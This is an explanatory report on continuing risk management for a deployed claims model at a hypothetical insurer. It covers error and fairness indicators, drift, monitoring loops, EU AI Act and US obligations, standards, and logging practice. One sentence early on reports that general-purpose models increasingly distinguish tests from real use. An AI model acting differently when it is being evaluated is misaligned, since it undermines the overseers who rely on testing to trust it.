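# Continuous risk management for a deployed AI model: tracking error, discrimination and environmental harm, and acting when a limit is crossed

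## Why a deployed model needs continuing risk management

Continuing risk management of a deployed AI model means that, after launch, an organisation checks whether the model is causing harm, compares that harm with the level it agreed to accept, and intervenes when the harm exceeds that level. The harms considered here are wrong outputs, unequal treatment of groups of people, and environmental damage from computing. A test before launch covers only the data, users and workload at that time, all of which keep changing.

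Ordinary software tends to fail with a crash or an error message, but a model that has gone wrong keeps returning answers in the right format and at the usual speed. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* and describe these as silent failures, in which the system keeps running while its accuracy or fairness gets worse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report* that pre-launch testing has become harder to rely on for general-purpose models, because they now more often distinguish a test from real use. Simpler models don't have that problem, but the conditions in which they are used still change after launch.

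### An insurer's claims model

A hypothetical insurer uses a model that receives 20,000 claims a month and either pays each claim at once or sends it to staff for manual investigation. Of these claims, 2,000 come from group B, customers whom the insurer must take care not to treat worse than the rest. The model can err by paying a claim that should have been investigated or by delaying one that should have been paid.

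Before approving the model, staff checked its decisions on 5,000 claims and found 400 wrong, an error rate of 8%. The error rate is an indicator, meaning a number the insurer tracks because it believes the number changes with a particular harm. The 8% is the baseline, the value at approval with which the insurer compares every later value. Managers also set a tolerance, the further harm they would accept, of 2 percentage points, which puts the ceiling at 10%. The tolerance is easier to debate as a number of claims than as a percentage. On 20,000 claims a month, it allows 400 more wrong decisions, 2,000 instead of 1,600.

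To measure the current error rate, the insurer needs labels, meaning the correct answers for individual claims. Investigated claims eventually get labels, but claims that the model pays at once normally never do, because nobody looks at them again. So each month people re-review 500 randomly chosen claims from both routes. They should find about 40 errors if nothing has changed, and about 50 if the error rate has reached the edge of the tolerance. Random sampling typically shifts the count by about six either way, so a single month's count is weak evidence of whether the error rate has risen. The estimate for group B is even less certain, because only about 50 of the 500 claims will be theirs.

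### What changes after launch

Claims change when the insurer launches a product, a storm hits a region, or a price comparison site brings in younger customers. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on policyholders who volunteered for a monitoring programme, which may not transfer to those who declined. The insurer can also cause the change by altering its settlement process. *Supervising the Chain Ladder* (2026), a paper on forecasting how claims develop over time, points out that past data then no longer represent the present, and a forecast fitted to all of them gets the timing systematically wrong.

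People also adapt to the model. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) describes how otherwise healthy patients might behave like sick ones once a deployed model governs who receives additional treatment. Similarly, if claimants learn that an insurer's model passes small claims without review, more claims could arrive just under the threshold. Retraining can create a slower feedback problem. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) repeats an older warning that a system can amplify its own biases when it influences the data it later trains on. If the insurer retrains only on its investigators' findings, the new model learns only from claims that the old model flagged as suspicious.

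Retraining is the standard remedy for an ageing model, but it is also a source of new risk. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) explains that short insurance contracts lead insurers to retrain often, and that an update can considerably change both a model's structure and its predictions, sometimes enough for people to reject the new model. Often one organisation supplies the model (the provider) and another uses it (the deployer), and the deployer may have little say over when a new version arrives.

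A rise in the number of claims increases harm even when nothing else changes. At 40,000 claims a month, the same 8% error rate means 3,200 wrong decisions. The investigators' queue also grows, so customers whose claims are wrongly held wait longer. Electricity use rises roughly in step with the number of claims, so environmental damage can keep growing even if the model's answers don't get worse.

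### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives, in the outcomes it predicts, or in the relation between them. Here X is the details of a claim and Y is the correct answer, "pay" or "investigate". P(X) is how often each kind of claim arrives, P(Y) is the share of claims with each correct answer, and P(Y|X) is the chance that a claim with given details should be investigated.

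| What drifts | In symbols | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | P(X) | covariate shift, data drift, virtual drift |
| Base rates | P(Y) | prior probability shift, label drift |
| Relation between input and outcome | P(Y\|X) | concept drift, concept shift, real drift |

**Drift in inputs.** The insurer's customers become younger, and claims for cracked phones replace claims for burst pipes. A phone claim with given details is no more suspicious than before, but the model may have been trained on few phone claims and may assess them poorly. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses a similar example, a business whose customer demographics change.

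**Drift in base rates.** In a recession more people exaggerate their losses, so a larger share of claims deserves investigation, even though exaggerated claims look the same as before. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) formally defines this drift as a change in P(Y), the share of claims in each class, while P(X|Y), the appearance of claims within each class, stays fixed. The drift can still change the right decision on an individual claim. Suppose a pattern of details appears in 30% of the claims that deserve investigation and in 3% of the others. If 5% of all claims deserve investigation, a claim with this pattern deserves it about 34% of the time. If 10% do, the figure rises to about 53%.

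**Drift in the relation** between claim details and fraud means that the same details no longer indicate the same risk of fraud. When bumpers were plain plastic, a £2,500 bill for a new one was a warning sign. Manufacturers now put sensors in bumpers, so the bill is normal, but the model still refers honest customers for investigation. Fraudsters cause the same kind of drift when they change their methods, which can lead the model to miss fraud. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020), a survey of a related field, reports that the literature in that field discusses this kind of drift most.

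Real cases mix all of these. A recession changes both who claims and how honestly they claim. Terminology also varies. *Frouros* (2022), which presents a software library for detecting drift, notes that there has traditionally been little consensus on terms and definitions. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of X and Y, which covers every row of the table. Anyone buying a tool that "detects drift" should ask which rows it covers, because many tools monitor only the inputs, which need no labels.

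Drift can also occur without harm. If the insurer takes on thousands of simple windscreen claims, the model's inputs will have drifted a long way, but its error rate may well fall. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes the link between a model's losses and real drift as vague and heavily dependent on the type of model and the set-up. A drift signal gives the insurer a reason to look for harm. Detecting drift, and any rise in errors that accompanies it, is a separate statistical problem.

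### Risk, harm and the control loop

Harm is the damage itself, such as a family waiting six weeks for money it was owed, or customers in group B waiting longer than others for no good reason. Risk concerns harm that could happen. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. An 8% error rate is therefore a much greater risk on claims for burnt-down houses than on claims for windscreens, because each error does more damage.

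Residual risk is the risk that remains once controls are in place. The insurer has staff who can overrule the model and a complaints desk for customers, and these catch some of the mistakes. When managers approved the model, they accepted the remaining risk based on the evidence they had then, which becomes outdated over time.

Keeping it current takes a loop. In the insurer's case it runs like this:

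1. Measure. Staff re-review the month's 500 claims and count the errors.
2. Compare. Someone sets the result against the limit, the value of the indicator that obliges someone to reduce the risk or stop the use.
3. Decide. A named person with the authority to do so chooses a response.
4. Act. The insurer might retrain the model, return to an earlier version, or switch to a fallback, the arrangement that takes over when the model is off. Here that would probably mean people handling the claims.
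5. Check. Staff measure again to see whether the harm has come down, and whether the fix has caused another one.

The tolerance differs from the limit because it applies to the harm itself, which nobody observes directly. The limit is a number on a dashboard, and the insurer has to allow for sampling noise and late labels when choosing it.

*Reshaping the SDLC* similarly describes maintenance as a closed loop. Monitors estimate how far a system has moved from its validated range, and controllers then choose whether to continue, retrain, roll back, fall back or escalate. Naveed and colleagues sort monitoring practice into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. Their list ends with the response, but the fifth step above matters because a response can fail and because a retrained model is in effect a new model that needs its own baseline.

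### Monitoring a model and managing its risks

Risk management involves working out who a model hurts, how much of that harm is acceptable and who has to act. An organisation can do hardly any of this even if it is good at monitoring whether the model works.

A simulation in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) shows that a check on a model's overall performance can miss harm to one group. It runs a fraud model over 500 batches of 1,000 transactions, about 4% of them fraudulent. About 30% of the transactions belong to a segment that has no bearing on fraud and represents a protected group. From batch 300 onwards, after a simulated retrain, the model treats that segment as more suspicious. Total regret, roughly the overall loss from the model's wrong decisions, rises by only 3% and does not reach its alarm trigger in the remaining 200 batches. A different monitor,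 which needs no access to the model's internals and no advance knowledge of which feature to watch, crosses its trigger after 13 batches. The researchers introduced the fault themselves, so the result is limited evidence of how well their monitor would work at a real insurer.

Deciding who acts is harder when two organisations share a system. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that, in medicine, developers track drift and system stability, while the organisations that adopt a product check its safety in use. That seems a sensible default for insurance too, since the provider can't see which customers had to wait, but somebody has to write the division down. Naveed and colleagues found unclear responsibilities and missing skills among the most common complaints, in 30 of their sources. They also found that software now does most of the detecting and alerting,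 while people still do most of the setting up and investigating.

There is little evidence that any of this works. Of the 78 sources in that review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. Most of the 45 come from outside the academic literature, largely from the websites of companies that sell monitoring tools.

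### What NIST found in 2026

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the most direct account of the state of practice. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme. The report records what practitioners find difficult about monitoring, but does not measure how often monitoring fails. It focuses mainly on generative AI, though Rao, Keller and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning.

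They divide monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operational: does it maintain a consistent service?
- human factors: is it transparent to people, and are its outputs good?
- security: is it safe from attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

Participants repeatedly raised the lack of trusted guidelines and standards for monitoring methods and tools. Under functionality, they also named setting baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. The insurer needs both for the second step of its loop, but at the time of the workshops the field had no agreed way to choose them. The insurer's 2 points are a management decision that no standard would have supplied. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can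 act on it?" Rao and colleagues also list the role of monitoring within overall risk management as an open question.

That had not gone away by the autumn. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a later workshop with more than 400 participants, still counts clarifying responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the bulletin's term where earlier NIST texts have "AI".)

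Environmental harm has no category of its own among the six. It would fit best under large-scale impacts, and the computing behind it partly under operational monitoring, but neither definition mentions it. Unequal treatment appears under large-scale impacts only as a participant's question about whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others, with no method for answering it. Other prominent references won't fill these gaps. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to emerging risks from the most capable systems, dropping the bias and environmental impacts covered in the 2025 edition. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is under revision, and the White House has told NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion and to climate change. Whatever the law may require where it operates, the insurer will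 have to find indicators of unequal treatment and environmental harm elsewhere or develop them itself.

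## What laws and standards require after deployment

Whether an organisation has a legal duty to keep checking a model depends on its role, its sector and where it operates. In the European Union, it depends most of all on the model's purpose, because the AI Act attaches its main continuing duties to a closed list of "high-risk" uses. The United States has no such general law, so duties there come from sector supervisors, rules for federal agencies and individual states. Voluntary standards address many of the same issues but have no legal force of their own.

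### Which rules reach the insurer

Under the AI Act, as marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an organisation is the provider of an AI system if it develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it into service under its own name, even if only for its own use. An insurer that builds and uses its own claims model is therefore both provider and deployer. The Act also covers providers and deployers based outside the EU when someone uses the system's output in the EU.

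The only insurance uses on the high-risk list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude claims management, even in health insurance, because checking a claim is a different task from assessing a customer's risk. Home and motor insurance are not on the list. The insurer's model deals with burst pipes, phones and windscreens, so it is very probably not high-risk, and the three articles discussed below don't bind the insurer or its supplier. This is slightly odd, because a wrongly delayed payment can do great harm to a family whose house has burnt down. The classification could still change, because the Commission took comments until 23 July 2026 and its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page describes the text as a draft awaiting formal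 adoption.

Insurance law applies to an insurer's AI system whether or not the AI Act lists the system as high-risk. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) explains how in its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), addressed to national supervisors. The opinion covers insurance systems that are neither high-risk nor prohibited, and interprets existing laws such as Solvency II, the EU's main law on how insurers govern themselves and hold capital. Its subjects include fairness, record-keeping and human oversight, but EIOPA (2025) stresses that the opinion creates no new requirements. The insurer therefore has a general duty to govern its risks and must work out for itself what that means for a claims model.

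If it used a model to price life insurance, it would become the deployer of a high-risk system. It would also have the provider's duties if it had built the model.

### What a provider must do in the EU

The Commission publishes the amended Act online. In that text, Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life. The provider has to:

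1. identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
2. estimate those risks, both in intended use and in foreseeable misuse;
3. evaluate any further risks that appear in data gathered after launch;
4. adopt measures against the risks it has identified.

Article 9 requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who judges or on what scale. It also requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. The provider chooses the values, which need only suit the system's purpose. The insurer's tolerance of 2 percentage points would be the right kind of threshold, as would 1 point or 5 if the provider could defend it. The testing must happen before launch, and after that the Act requires "regular systematic review" without fixing an interval.

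Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider can do little, for example, if customers wait because the deployer has too few investigators. Article 9 doesn't list environmental damage among its harms, although the Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to the environment.

The data for the third step come from the post-market monitoring system that Article 72 requires. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, so waiting for complaints wouldn't be enough. The data must let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical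 documentation. Deployers will hold much of the evidence, so a provider would be wise to settle access to it in the contract.

Some providers already monitor products under other EU laws. Article 72(4) lets them add the AI elements to an existing plan if the combined plan gives equivalent protection. This option covers high-risk systems that fall under listed product laws and already have such a plan. It also covers financial institutions that provide high-risk systems for essential services, a category that includes credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing. An insurer that built its own model for pricing life insurance could therefore extend the monitoring it already does under financial services law. It would still have to check that the existing plan covers harm to customers as well as to the insurer.

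### What a deployer must do in the EU

Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor its operation "on the basis of the instructions for use". If those instructions are vague, it is unclear what the deployer must monitor. A deployer that controls the input data must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, so it is partly responsible for drift in inputs.

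Article 26 goes further than either of the provider's articles. If the deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend the use. The Act takes its meaning of "risk" here from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which refers to harm beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for the product's purpose. The decision to switch a model off therefore again depends on a judgment about what is acceptable, which the deployer will have to make during a problem if it hasn't done so beforehand.

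Banks and insurers that comply with the internal governance rules of financial services law count as having met the monitoring duty. This spares them a second set of paperwork, but EIOPA describes the insurance rules as broad and technologically neutral, so they give little guidance on monitoring a particular model. The provision mentions only the monitoring duty, so on a plain reading the duty to suspend and report still applies.

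### The new European dates

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed most of this. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The dates that matter for monitoring are now:

- **2 September 2027:** deadline for the Commission to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template.
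- **2 December 2027:** duties start for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring or recruitment. The earlier date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028:** duties start for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices.
- **2 August 2030:** deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use.

In practice, Articles 9, 26 and 72 should start to apply together, although only the first two are in the chapter that is formally delayed. Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are also in the delayed chapter.

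The original Act would have had the Commission set a binding, harmonised template for monitoring plans. Parliament and the Council removed that power so that providers could fit monitoring to their own organisation. Their explanatory text calls the new template voluntary, but Article 72(4) still refers to "using the template" when a provider merges its plans. Providers of stand-alone systems will have three months between the guidance deadline and the start of their duties, so they can't sensibly wait for the guidance before designing a plan.

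The Omnibus also confirms a large exemption for existing systems. Unless it is meant for public authorities, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Further copies of the same type and model are exempt too. This gives providers a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, even when an ageing model needs attention. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". That term excludes changes the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. An older system may never have had that assessment, so it is hard to tell how much routine retraining it can undergo before the exemption ends.

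### American bank supervision

*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It concerns banks, so it doesn't apply to the insurer, but it describes monitoring in more practical terms than the AI Act does.

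Under SR 26-2, ongoing monitoring means evaluating whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. Banks also compare the model's outputs with what later happened. If the results stay outside a bank's own performance thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. A monitoring plan may include procedures for responding to problems. How often a bank monitors a model depends on the type of model, the availability of new data and how much the bank relies on the output. A bank that buys a model should monitor it in the same way, even if the vendor withholds the code and training data, which would be a useful practice for any deployer.

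None of this guidance is enforceable. The three regulators state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that stem from poor model risk management. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". For those systems, the regulators tell banks only to let their own governance practices determine the controls. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, says the regulators plan to request information on how banks use them.

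SR 26-2 defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences, and its examples are financial loss, errors in reporting and flawed management decisions. A bank could follow the guidance closely and still miss unequal treatment of customers if it costs the bank nothing.

### Federal agencies and Colorado

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which set rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, then monitor them for poor performance and adverse impacts, with periodic human review. The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt these practices. An agency that doesn't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. This consequence is firmer than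 any in SR 26-2, though each agency still decides what performance is good enough. M-25-21 replaced a memorandum that was barely a year old, so agencies and their suppliers should confirm that it is still in force before they build a process around it.

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before deployers of high-risk systems had to start running a risk management programme and assessing the systems' impact. The replacement, SB 26-189, does not require deployers to run a risk programme. According to an analysis from that month by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Deployers will then have to tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them. After an adverse outcome, they must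 explain the decision, let the person correct inaccurate data, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. Developers must supply instructions for monitoring.

Notices and reviews can correct individual decisions, but they are a poor substitute for monitoring. A customer can't see the model's error rate, and someone whose claim was wrongly paid because of a model error has no reason to ask for a review.

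Insurers are a partial exception. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, insurers subject to Colorado's separate 2021 law on algorithms and outside consumer data generally count as compliant with SB 26-189. The 2021 law requires a risk management framework and ongoing monitoring, both aimed at unfair discrimination. Depending on its line of insurance and the data it uses, a Colorado insurer could therefore keep a continuing duty that companies in other sectors have just lost.

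### Voluntary standards

NIST's voluntary US AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations monitor a system's behaviour in production, plan periodic reviews, and give named people the means to override or deactivate a system that no longer performs as intended. An organisation's post-deployment plan should also cover appeals, incident response and retirement of the system. The framework explicitly does not prescribe a risk tolerance.

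ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation, and outside auditors can certify compliance with it. The organisation must decide what to monitor, how and when, and keep evidence of the results. It must also repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. Because the certificate covers the management system, a certified organisation could still have a model with an unacceptable error rate.

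ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, gives guidance on AI risk, but organisations cannot be certified against it. It builds on the general risk standard ISO 31000, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Those objectives are usually the organisation's own, whereas the AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. An insurer that adopts the ISO approach should therefore include fair and prompt payment in its objectives. Otherwise, a pattern of wrongful but profitable payment delays might not count as a risk.

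The EU intends to link its law to more specific technical standards. Once the Official Journal lists a "harmonised" standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. ISO/IEC 42001 certification doesn't by itself create that presumption. The harmonised standards are late, and Parliament and the Council cite the delay as one reason for moving the AI Act's dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, adds that the Commission must now request unified standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws. The European standards bodies released a draft quality management standard, prEN 18286, for public comment in late 2025. Until the final standards arrive, providers have to decide for themselves what terms such as "appropriate" thresholds mean.

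### Processes and numbers

Most of these laws and standards require a process. The few that set numbers do so for records, deadlines and the size of the organisation, and none sets a numerical limit on how much harm a model may do.

| Text | Numbers relevant to continuing duties | Left to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | None | Metrics, thresholds, acceptable residual risk, interval between reviews |
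| AI Act, Article 26 | At least six months of logs | What counts as a reason to suspend use |
| AI Act, Article 72 | None | Which data to collect, and how |
| SR 26-2 | Mainly for banks above $30 billion in assets | Performance thresholds, frequency of monitoring |
| M-25-21 | One year for agencies to comply | Adequate performance, interval between reviews |
| SB 26-189 | Adverse-outcome notice within 30 days; records for three years | Form of human review, within the law's conditions |
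| NIST framework | None | Risk tolerance, frequency of review |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | What to measure, by what method and when |

An auditor can use these texts to check whether the insurer set a limit in advance, measured against it and acted on the result, but has much less basis in them for objecting to the limit itself. An insurer that tolerates 10% wrong decisions and one that tolerates 15% could both comply, so managers need to record why they chose their figure and who would be affected by the extra errors.

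## Choosing what to measure and reusing the monitoring already in place

The insurer has to choose its own metrics. It may already have much of the raw data, because a team that runs a model usually also runs software that records the model's inputs and outputs. But the insurer should list the harms before it looks at that software, or the list will tend to contain only the harms the software measures.

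### From a harm to an indicator

A description of a harm should include who gets hurt. "Customers wait weeks for money they are owed because the model sent their claims to investigation" is therefore better than "Model accuracy falls". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 also defines risk in terms of harm to people. The paper covers the most capable general-purpose systems, but defining risk this way suits a claims model too.

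Ziosi and colleagues also advise looking beyond a system's intended use. At the insurer, a sales team might start using the model's suspicion scores to decide which customers to offer a renewal. Nobody would have tested the model for that use, and none of the claims indicators would change.

For wrongly delayed payments, the insurer could get from the harm to an indicator like this:

1. Name who could be hurt, and how. Honest customers wait for their money, and the damage grows with the sum and the length of the wait.
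2. Find a quantity that moves with the harm. The monthly re-review of 500 claims gives the share that the model wrongly delayed. It doesn't show how long people waited, so the insurer also tracks the days from claim to payment.
3. Take a baseline. The 400 errors found at approval mix wrongful delays with wrongful payments, so staff have to count the delays separately. Investigation times from before approval can supply the baseline for the wait.
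4. Name an owner. The head of claims is a better choice than a data scientist, because the remedy may be more investigators.
5. Decide how often to read it. The re-review produces one figure a month, so looking at it daily adds nothing. The investigation queue changes every day and deserves at least a weekly look.
6. Write down what would make it misleading. A reviewer who can see the model's decision may lean towards agreeing with it, which makes the error rate look too low. Waits also get shorter if staff close difficult claims by refusing them.

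The last problem is an example of Goodhart's law, which participants in the 2025 NIST workshops named as a major challenge. Rao and colleagues cite the usual definition, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control purposes. If the insurer pays bonuses for short waits, refusing claims becomes an easy way to earn them. Tracking both waits and successful appeals against refusals would make this harder to hide.

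### Early and late indicators

Suppose an update makes the model wrongly flag more honest phone claims as suspicious. On the first day, the share of claims sent for investigation rises. Over the next few weeks, investigators clear an unusually high number of them, and staff then find more wrongful delays in the monthly re-review. Customers complain when they lose patience, and the insurer takes longer still to decide which complaints to uphold. The insurer may not see that it has lost customers until their policies come up for renewal, up to a year later.

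The early indicators leave time to act, but they are weak evidence of harm, because more claims also go to investigation after a storm or when fraud increases. Upheld complaints and financial losses are much more direct evidence, but they appear only after the harm has reached many people. Like any drift signal, an early indicator is a reason to look for harm, for example by re-reviewing extra phone claims now instead of waiting for the monthly sample. Evidently AI, which publishes an open-source monitoring library, similarly treats drift in inputs and predictions as a proxy when labels are missing. It suggests that drift could prompt a team to label more cases, or to pause the model and make decisions another way.

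Overrides, where staff reverse the model's decision, come fairly early and involve human judgment. Investigators see only the claims the model flagged, though, so their overrides can reveal wrongful delays but not wrongful payments. The override rate can also fall for bad reasons, such as staff being tired or trusting the model too much, so a fall needs explaining as much as a rise does.

### Why complaints and appeals belong in the record

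Complaints are a bad way to estimate how often a model makes mistakes. If the model wrongly delayed 800 customers a month and one in 50 complained, the insurer would receive 16 complaints. If wrongful delays then rose by a quarter, it would receive about 20, but a count of 16 typically varies by about four through chance alone.

The people who give feedback are also unusual. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore automated surveys unless they are unhappy. According to research in the same review, people may also not report a problem if reporting is too burdensome or if they don't know they can. A low number of complaints from group B is therefore no evidence that the group is doing well.

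Even so, a single complaint can reveal a harm that nobody thought to measure. A customer might explain that the online form rejected a foreign repair bill, the model treated the bill as missing, and three phone calls didn't help. None of this would appear in an error rate. The insurer should look up the decision behind each complaint and search for other claims with the same feature.

NIST's *Manage*, part of the playbook that accompanies its AI framework, recommends seeking feedback from groups the system may affect as well as from its users. At the insurer, the model's users are employees, so a plan that collected only user feedback would miss the claimants.

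Successful appeals also provide labels, but only for people who chose to appeal, so adding these labels to the ones from the 500 randomly chosen claims would distort the error rate.

### What monitoring tools already record

An ordinary monitoring system has one layer for the service and another for individual decisions. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform, the service layer covers response times, waiting requests, output speed and processor use (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI Announces New observability capability For Inference Endpoints*, 2026). Some of the terms can mislead a risk manager. "Queue depth" is the number of requests waiting for the model, not customers waiting for an investigator, and "errors" usually means failed requests rather than claims the model got wrong.

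Microsoft's Azure cloud collects service metrics automatically, but a team has to turn on the recording of decisions. Each record can then contain the inputs, the output, the time, the model version and an identifier linking input to output, according to Microsoft's *Collect production data from models deployed for real-time inferencing*. In AWS's sample record, the output is a probability. If the insurer's model also outputs a probability, the log will contain a suspicion score. The cut-off that turns this score into "pay" or "investigate" may be in separate software, so the insurer needs to record the cut-off as well as the score.

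These logs can be much less complete than they look. AWS's *Capture data from real-time endpoint* lists a default sampling rate of 20% for its Python toolkit. At that rate, the insurer would capture only 4,000 of its 20,000 monthly claims. It would have no captured record for about 400 of the 500 claims that staff re-review, or for about four in five of the decisions that customers complain about.

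Raising the rate to 100% fixes most of this, but AWS also stops capturing data when disks get too full, to protect the service. That could happen in the busy week after a storm, when claims are most unusual. On Azure, a logging failure raises an error by default, which makes gaps harder to miss but could interrupt a decision. On either platform, someone should regularly compare the number of records with the number of claims.

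Other software then analyses the records. Azure's standard set-up checks for drift in inputs, drift in predictions, and poor data quality. It doesn't check accuracy, because that requires labels (the true answers), which Microsoft's *Monitor the performance of models deployed to production* says the customer must collect. Evidently AI's *Product updates* also lists a column of true answers as a requirement for checking a classifier. A new installation can therefore fill a dashboard with metrics without measuring whether the model's decisions were right.

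The available monitoring tools also change. AWS closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can still use it. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends replacements that use Evidently for the statistical comparisons. The insurer should keep its records and baselines in its own storage, in a format that other tools can read.

### What the insurer has and what it lacks

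| Harm | Indicator | Existing data | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers wait for money that the model should have paid at once | Share of re-reviewed claims wrongly delayed; days from claim to payment | Decision log; dates in the claims system | Labels beyond the monthly 500; a link between the two systems |
| Policyholders bear the cost of claims that needed investigation | Share of re-reviewed claims wrongly paid; losses discovered later | Decision log; payment records | Labels beyond the monthly 500 |
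| Group B customers fare worse than others | Immediate payments, wrongful delays and waits, by group | Decision log; claims system | Group membership; enough labels for group B |
| Customers can't get a mistake corrected | Upheld complaints; successful appeals; time to a final answer | Complaints system | Claim numbers on complaints; the experience of people who never complain |
| Computing damages the environment | Electricity and emissions, in total and per claim | Compute use; number of requests | Metered energy; the supplier's figures |

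Missing labels are usually the most expensive gap to fill. Rao and colleagues cite research reporting that labels are often late, costly or unavailable after deployment. Group membership appears in a decision log only if the model uses it as an input. Microsoft's sample monitor for a credit model can check columns for sex and education because the credit data contain them. An insurer that deliberately excludes such information from its model won't have it in the log either. A chart of processor use shows how busy the machines are, but converting that into electricity use requires a separate method.

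### Joining the records

The decision log is much more useful if the insurer can connect each decision with what happened next. Each entry therefore needs an identifier that also appears in the claims and complaints systems. The claim number is the obvious choice, because complaints staff wouldn't recognize an identifier generated by the monitoring tool.

Azure's identifier may not be unique, because Azure groups requests that arrive close together and all the rows in a group can share one identifier. Two claims filed seconds apart could then be hard to separate, and a complaint about one could be attached to the other. Microsoft recommends that customers put their own identifier in a separate column.

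Four linked records would cover the insurer's needs:

| Record | Fields |
|---|---|
| Decision | Claim number, decision number, time, inputs, score, cut-off, decision, versions |
| Review | Claim number, decision number, correct answer, reason for the review, date |
| Complaint or appeal | Claim number, subject, date received, result, date of result |
| Group | Claim number, group, source of the information |

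The decision number distinguishes between assessments of the same claim, since the model may assess a claim twice, for example after the customer adds a photograph. Recording the reason for the review lets analysts separate randomly chosen claims from appeals and investigations, and calculate the error rate from the random ones alone. The dates let an auditor reconstruct what the insurer knew at the time.

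Some complaints won't match a decision record. A customer may complain by phone and give only a name, or one complaint may cover three claims. The insurer should track the share of complaints it can't match, because an indicator based on the rest could be badly skewed.

The insurer should keep group data in a separate store that only a few analysts can open. These analysts can join it to the decisions and publish totals, but claims handlers and the model have no access to it. Rao and colleagues report a trade-off between privacy and detail. For example, a table that splits group B by town and type of claim could identify individuals. The insurer should also check that it has a legal basis for holding the data.

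Version stamps need to identify everything that affects a decision, including the model, the code that prepares its inputs, and the cut-off. If managers lower the cut-off, more customers wait even though the model is the same. A version field helps only if its value identifies the version in use, but in both of the Microsoft sample records that include the field, the value is "default".

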